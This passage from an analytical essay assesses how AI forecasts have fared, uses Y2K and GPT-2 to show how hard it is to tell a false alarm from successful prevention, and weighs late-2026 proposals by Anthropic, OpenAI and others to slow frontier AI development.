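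Predictions about self-driving cars failed more plainly. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use them within about five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. At the end of 2024, fully self-driving cars provided about 0.27 percent of ride-hailing trips in the United States, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

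By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and judged only one correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. Amodei was much closer than Hinton, since many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code.

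A list like this makes forecasters look more overexcited than they are. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date is wrong if the event comes later, but counts as correct even if the event comes sooner than the forecaster expected. The site also collects the "loudest" predictions, which rarely come from people who expect little to happen.

### Predictions that events overtook

The 2022 tournament is a fairer test, because forecasters gave numbers and could be wrong in either direction. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. AI had scored higher than participants expected on several benchmarks of mathematics and knowledge, and superforecasters had underestimated it most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that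 superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all subjects.

LEAP's experts have already made similar mistakes. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, and only 23 percent of experts expected 90 percent or more. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored above 90 percent on the hardest tier. In the eighth wave, experts predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

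LEAP's best-known surprise concerns the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20.4 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes about a year later. This is consistent with the 2040 forecast, since events with a 60 percent chance should usually happen, but the 2030 forecast was further off.

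Some of that caution came from the question's rules, which count a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, therefore gave a 2 percent chance by 2027 but 40 percent by 2030. The Navier–Stokes proof can't qualify before late 2028, and *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the proof's eligibility for the prize depends on a controversial loophole. The experts may therefore have underestimated AI and still given reasonable answers to the question.

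Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did much better. Early in 2025 he said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and press reports later suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. A rival solved it only a few months after the date this implied. Mayland had given the remark more weight than any other evidence, which helped him forecast better than the panel.

Researchers' general scepticism is harder to score. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI has since advanced a great deal, but the survey question had no deadline, people still disagree about whether AGI exists, and developers have changed their methods as well as making models larger. The survey shows what many specialists believed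 before the advances of 2026, but it is poor evidence about the models that followed.

### Whether forecasts of capability and impact go wrong in different ways

These cases suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will change the world. AI did better on benchmarks and in mathematics than forecasters expected, but radiologists and taxi drivers kept their jobs. Slow adoption would explain why AI's effects on work have lagged behind its abilities.

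But there are exceptions in both directions. Musk's prediction for 2025 was about capability and was far too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), also ran ahead of events. They built it around the year they considered most likely for AGI, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. They were grading their own work, and results varied widely between the measures they averaged. The newsletter Second Thoughts noted that AI's contribution to speeding up research had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. By November, Kokotajlo's group thought that the same measure was five months ahead of the scenario. The leading AI companies' revenue, a measure of impact, had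 risen above what *AI 2027* predicted.

The pattern may also reflect who made the forecasts. Most of the capability forecasts here come from surveys that averaged many people's answers, while most of the impact forecasts are bold claims by famous individuals. Cautious surveys may underestimate both capability and impact, and bold individuals may overestimate both, which would produce the same pattern even if the two were equally hard to predict.

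There are also too few cases to settle the matter. If an impact forecast were equally likely to be too early or too late, four forecasts would all be too early one time in 16. That result would be mildly suspicious in a random sample, but it means nothing here because people remember these four for failing so publicly. The benchmark surprises also aren't independent, since the rapid improvement of language models caused most of them. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

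A better test would compare the same people's forecasts of capability and impact, which LEAP makes possible. Its experts have so far underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They also predicted that self-driving cars would provide 7.3 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, which would require the cars' share to triple every year from the end of 2024. Mayland expected the share only to double each year, to 2.2 percent, because companies have to build the cars and win approval city by city. If the final figure is close to his, the same panel will have underestimated AI's abilities and overestimated its impact.

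## How to tell a false alarm from successful prevention

A warning about harm is harder to judge than a forecast about self-driving cars, because people who believe the warning may prevent the harm. If they succeed, the danger looks exaggerated afterwards, which is known as the preparedness paradox. A year without the harm could mean that the danger was never serious or that the precautions worked, and whoever paid for the precautions has a reason to prefer the second explanation.

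### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers often stored years as two digits, so many computers would treat the year 2000 as 1900. A bank's program might calculate that a loan made in 1995 was minus 95 years old. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion finding and correcting these errors, about $100 billion of it in the United States.

Some systems still failed. Equipment that collected radiation data at a Japanese nuclear plant stopped working, though without endangering anyone. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, an error nobody noticed until May. A faulty repair for the date problem, rather than the problem itself, disrupted the Pentagon's processing of spy-satellite pictures for several days. But power grids,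 banks and airlines kept running.

Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare for the Y2K bug than the richer English-speaking countries, and they also had few serious failures. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin concluded that the English-speaking countries had overreacted. The comparison is good evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary. Many organisations could have waited for their minor systems to fail and then repaired them.

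It is poor evidence that the whole world could safely have done nothing. Countries that prepared less used a lot of software that American companies had already corrected. They also relied less on computers, could more easily go back to paper, and could copy other countries' methods when they started late.

The best evidence of the Y2K danger came from tests before the deadline. Engineers could copy a system, set the copy's clock forward to 2000 and see what broke. If a payroll program crashed, the danger to the payroll was real, regardless of what later happened in Italy; if it ran normally, the repair could wait. AI developers can't set a clock forward, but before adding safeguards they can test how much a model helps with hacking or biology.

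### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two students had already published their own version in August.

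GPT-2 is easier to judge than the year 2000 problem because the precaution ended. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, but anyone could download it from November 2019, and the feared flood of convincing fakes did not follow. The model was therefore probably not very dangerous, and withholding it probably did not prevent a disaster.

The delay still wasn't foolish. It did little harm, mainly making outside researchers wait, and OpenAI wanted to practise releasing models cautiously before it had a more dangerous one. People have since used much better models for the purposes OpenAI listed, as in the Iranian operation that invented seven journalists. OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but worried about it several models too early. The delay may have permanently damaged companies' credibility, since sceptics can bring up GPT-2 whenever a company withholds a model, as Anthropic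 did with Mythos.

### How much to learn from quiet years

Suppose a harm has either a 20 percent or a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and both possibilities start out equally likely. The chance of three quiet years is 51 percent if the higher figure is right (0.8³) and 94 percent if the lower one is (0.98³). After three quiet years, the probability that the lower figure is right is therefore:

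0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.51) = 0.65

The quiet years have raised the probability of the lower figure from 50 to about 65 percent. That is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves a better than one-in-three chance that the danger is ten times as great. It would take 15 quiet years to raise the probability to 95 percent. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year, which is a poor assumption about AI.

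Now suppose the danger would be 20 percent a year without precautions, but precautions cut it to 2 percent. Quiet years are then just as likely as if the danger had always been 2 percent, so investigators can't tell a false alarm from successful prevention by counting quiet years, however many there are. They need other evidence, such as what happened where nobody took the precautions, what happens in a test without them, or a record of attacks the precautions stopped.

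### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

Governments and companies have to decide on precautions before they have this evidence. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of a loss of 1,000. If the chance of the loss is p, the precaution saves 0.1 × p × 1,000 on average, which exceeds its cost when p is above 1 percent. Yet at 1 percent, there would be no loss in 99 cases out of 100 even if nobody did anything.

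Across 1,000 separate dangers of this kind, each with a 2 percent chance of causing the loss, the expected number of losses is 20. Taking the precaution every time costs 1,000 and reduces that number to 18, which saves 2,000. The precaution is clearly worthwhile, but it changes the outcome in only two cases. In 980 it looks like a waste of money, and in 18 the loss happens anyway.

We should therefore judge a decision by what people knew, or could have found out, when they made it. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely was lucky, but still made a bad decision. A town that builds a sensible flood wall made a good decision even if no flood comes for fifty years.

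This doesn't justify every precaution. If the precaution in the example removed only a hundredth of the risk, the chance of the loss would have to exceed 10 percent to make it worthwhile. The formula also becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. For a loss of a billion, the threshold falls to one in 100 million, and nobody can tell whether a chance is above or below that.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk lack the kind of data insurers use to set prices, according to a summary of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. This lack of data is a good reason not to base a law on one person's estimate. But a government that rejects the precaution in the example is also judging that the chance is below 1 percent or that the precaution works less well than its supporters think.

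### Early restriction or resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late to prevent serious harm. The report does not recommend a policy.

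The case for acting before there is proof is strongest when the harm would be sudden or irreversible. The first conclusive proof that a model can help someone make a biological weapon might be an epidemic. Some precautions also take a long time to put in place, so a company that waits until a model is stolen to start protecting its models is too late. The case for acting early is weaker for job losses, which would probably happen more gradually.

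Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", than try to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) that the latter strategy is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Resilience spreads defences across society, for example by repairing software faster or detecting epidemics sooner.

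Suppose one control on AI models stops 90 percent of attacks, while each of four independent defences elsewhere stops half of those that reach it. The single control lets through 10 percent of attacks, and the four defences together let through about 6 percent. If one of the four fails, 12.5 percent get through. If the single control fails, perhaps because someone publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, every attack gets through. Using both approaches would let through only 0.6 percent, which is a good argument for doing so.

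Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because it is easier to justify intervening at a few AI companies than across society. Better disease surveillance may also take years to build, so that work too has to start before there is proof. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments that neglect resilience may later be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

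Caution can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If self-driving cars could do a tenth of the driving with half as many deaths per mile, each year of delay would mean about 2,000 more deaths. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise bans on AI legal advice, which may protect some people from bad advice but leave others with no advice at all. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people whom a delayed technology would have helped.

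### The November 2026 proposals

AI companies now face this choice. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said Anthropic was using the delay to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), and that no incident had prompted the decision.

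Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. The company has already given outside evaluators access similar to its employees' access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require such evaluators at every frontier company, along with risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the speed of development. The proposed waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

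OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods improved. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. Better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely fragments. Companies could adopt such a limit without agreeing on what counts as AGI. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

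Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects that perplexity covers only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but preferred it to counting computing power alone because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

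The AI Futures Project estimated how long several measures would delay advanced AI. The first three estimates come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes capping the share of a company's computing that goes to making AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
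|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
| 15 percent computing cap from January 2027 | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

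The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and the company can use any better methods its staff have found when training starts. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model, including those that would have helped build the next one.

These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low, and the group's forecasting model had badly underestimated the recent acceleration. Some benefits also shouldn't be measured in days of delay. If six weeks of work stops a foreign government from stealing the model, the delay is worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date.

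Amodei thinks the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", but he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because it would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI also says its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

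Lifland sees the same race as a reason to go further. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

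Others doubt that companies should set the pace. Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company winning the race. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that an expensive race to build the biggest models might not be good business. If so, slowing down costs the companies less than they imply, though a cheap precaution can still be useful. The education writer Stephen Downes dismissed OpenAI's plan as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits" (Downes, 2026, commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*).

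Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but earlier in November they argued against relying on it as the main way to keep society safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more work on defences that don't depend on a few companies' restraint.

If 2027 is quiet, supporters of these measures could say that they worked, and critics that they were never needed. Anthropic could provide better evidence by having outsiders try to break into its systems before and after the six-week delay, and by publishing every serious fault that evaluators find during a 14-day wait. Finding a fault that would otherwise have affected the next model would be direct evidence of prevention. Finding nothing would be harder to interpret, because even if one model in five had a fault that evaluators were sure to catch, they would have about a 7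 percent chance of finding none in 12 models.
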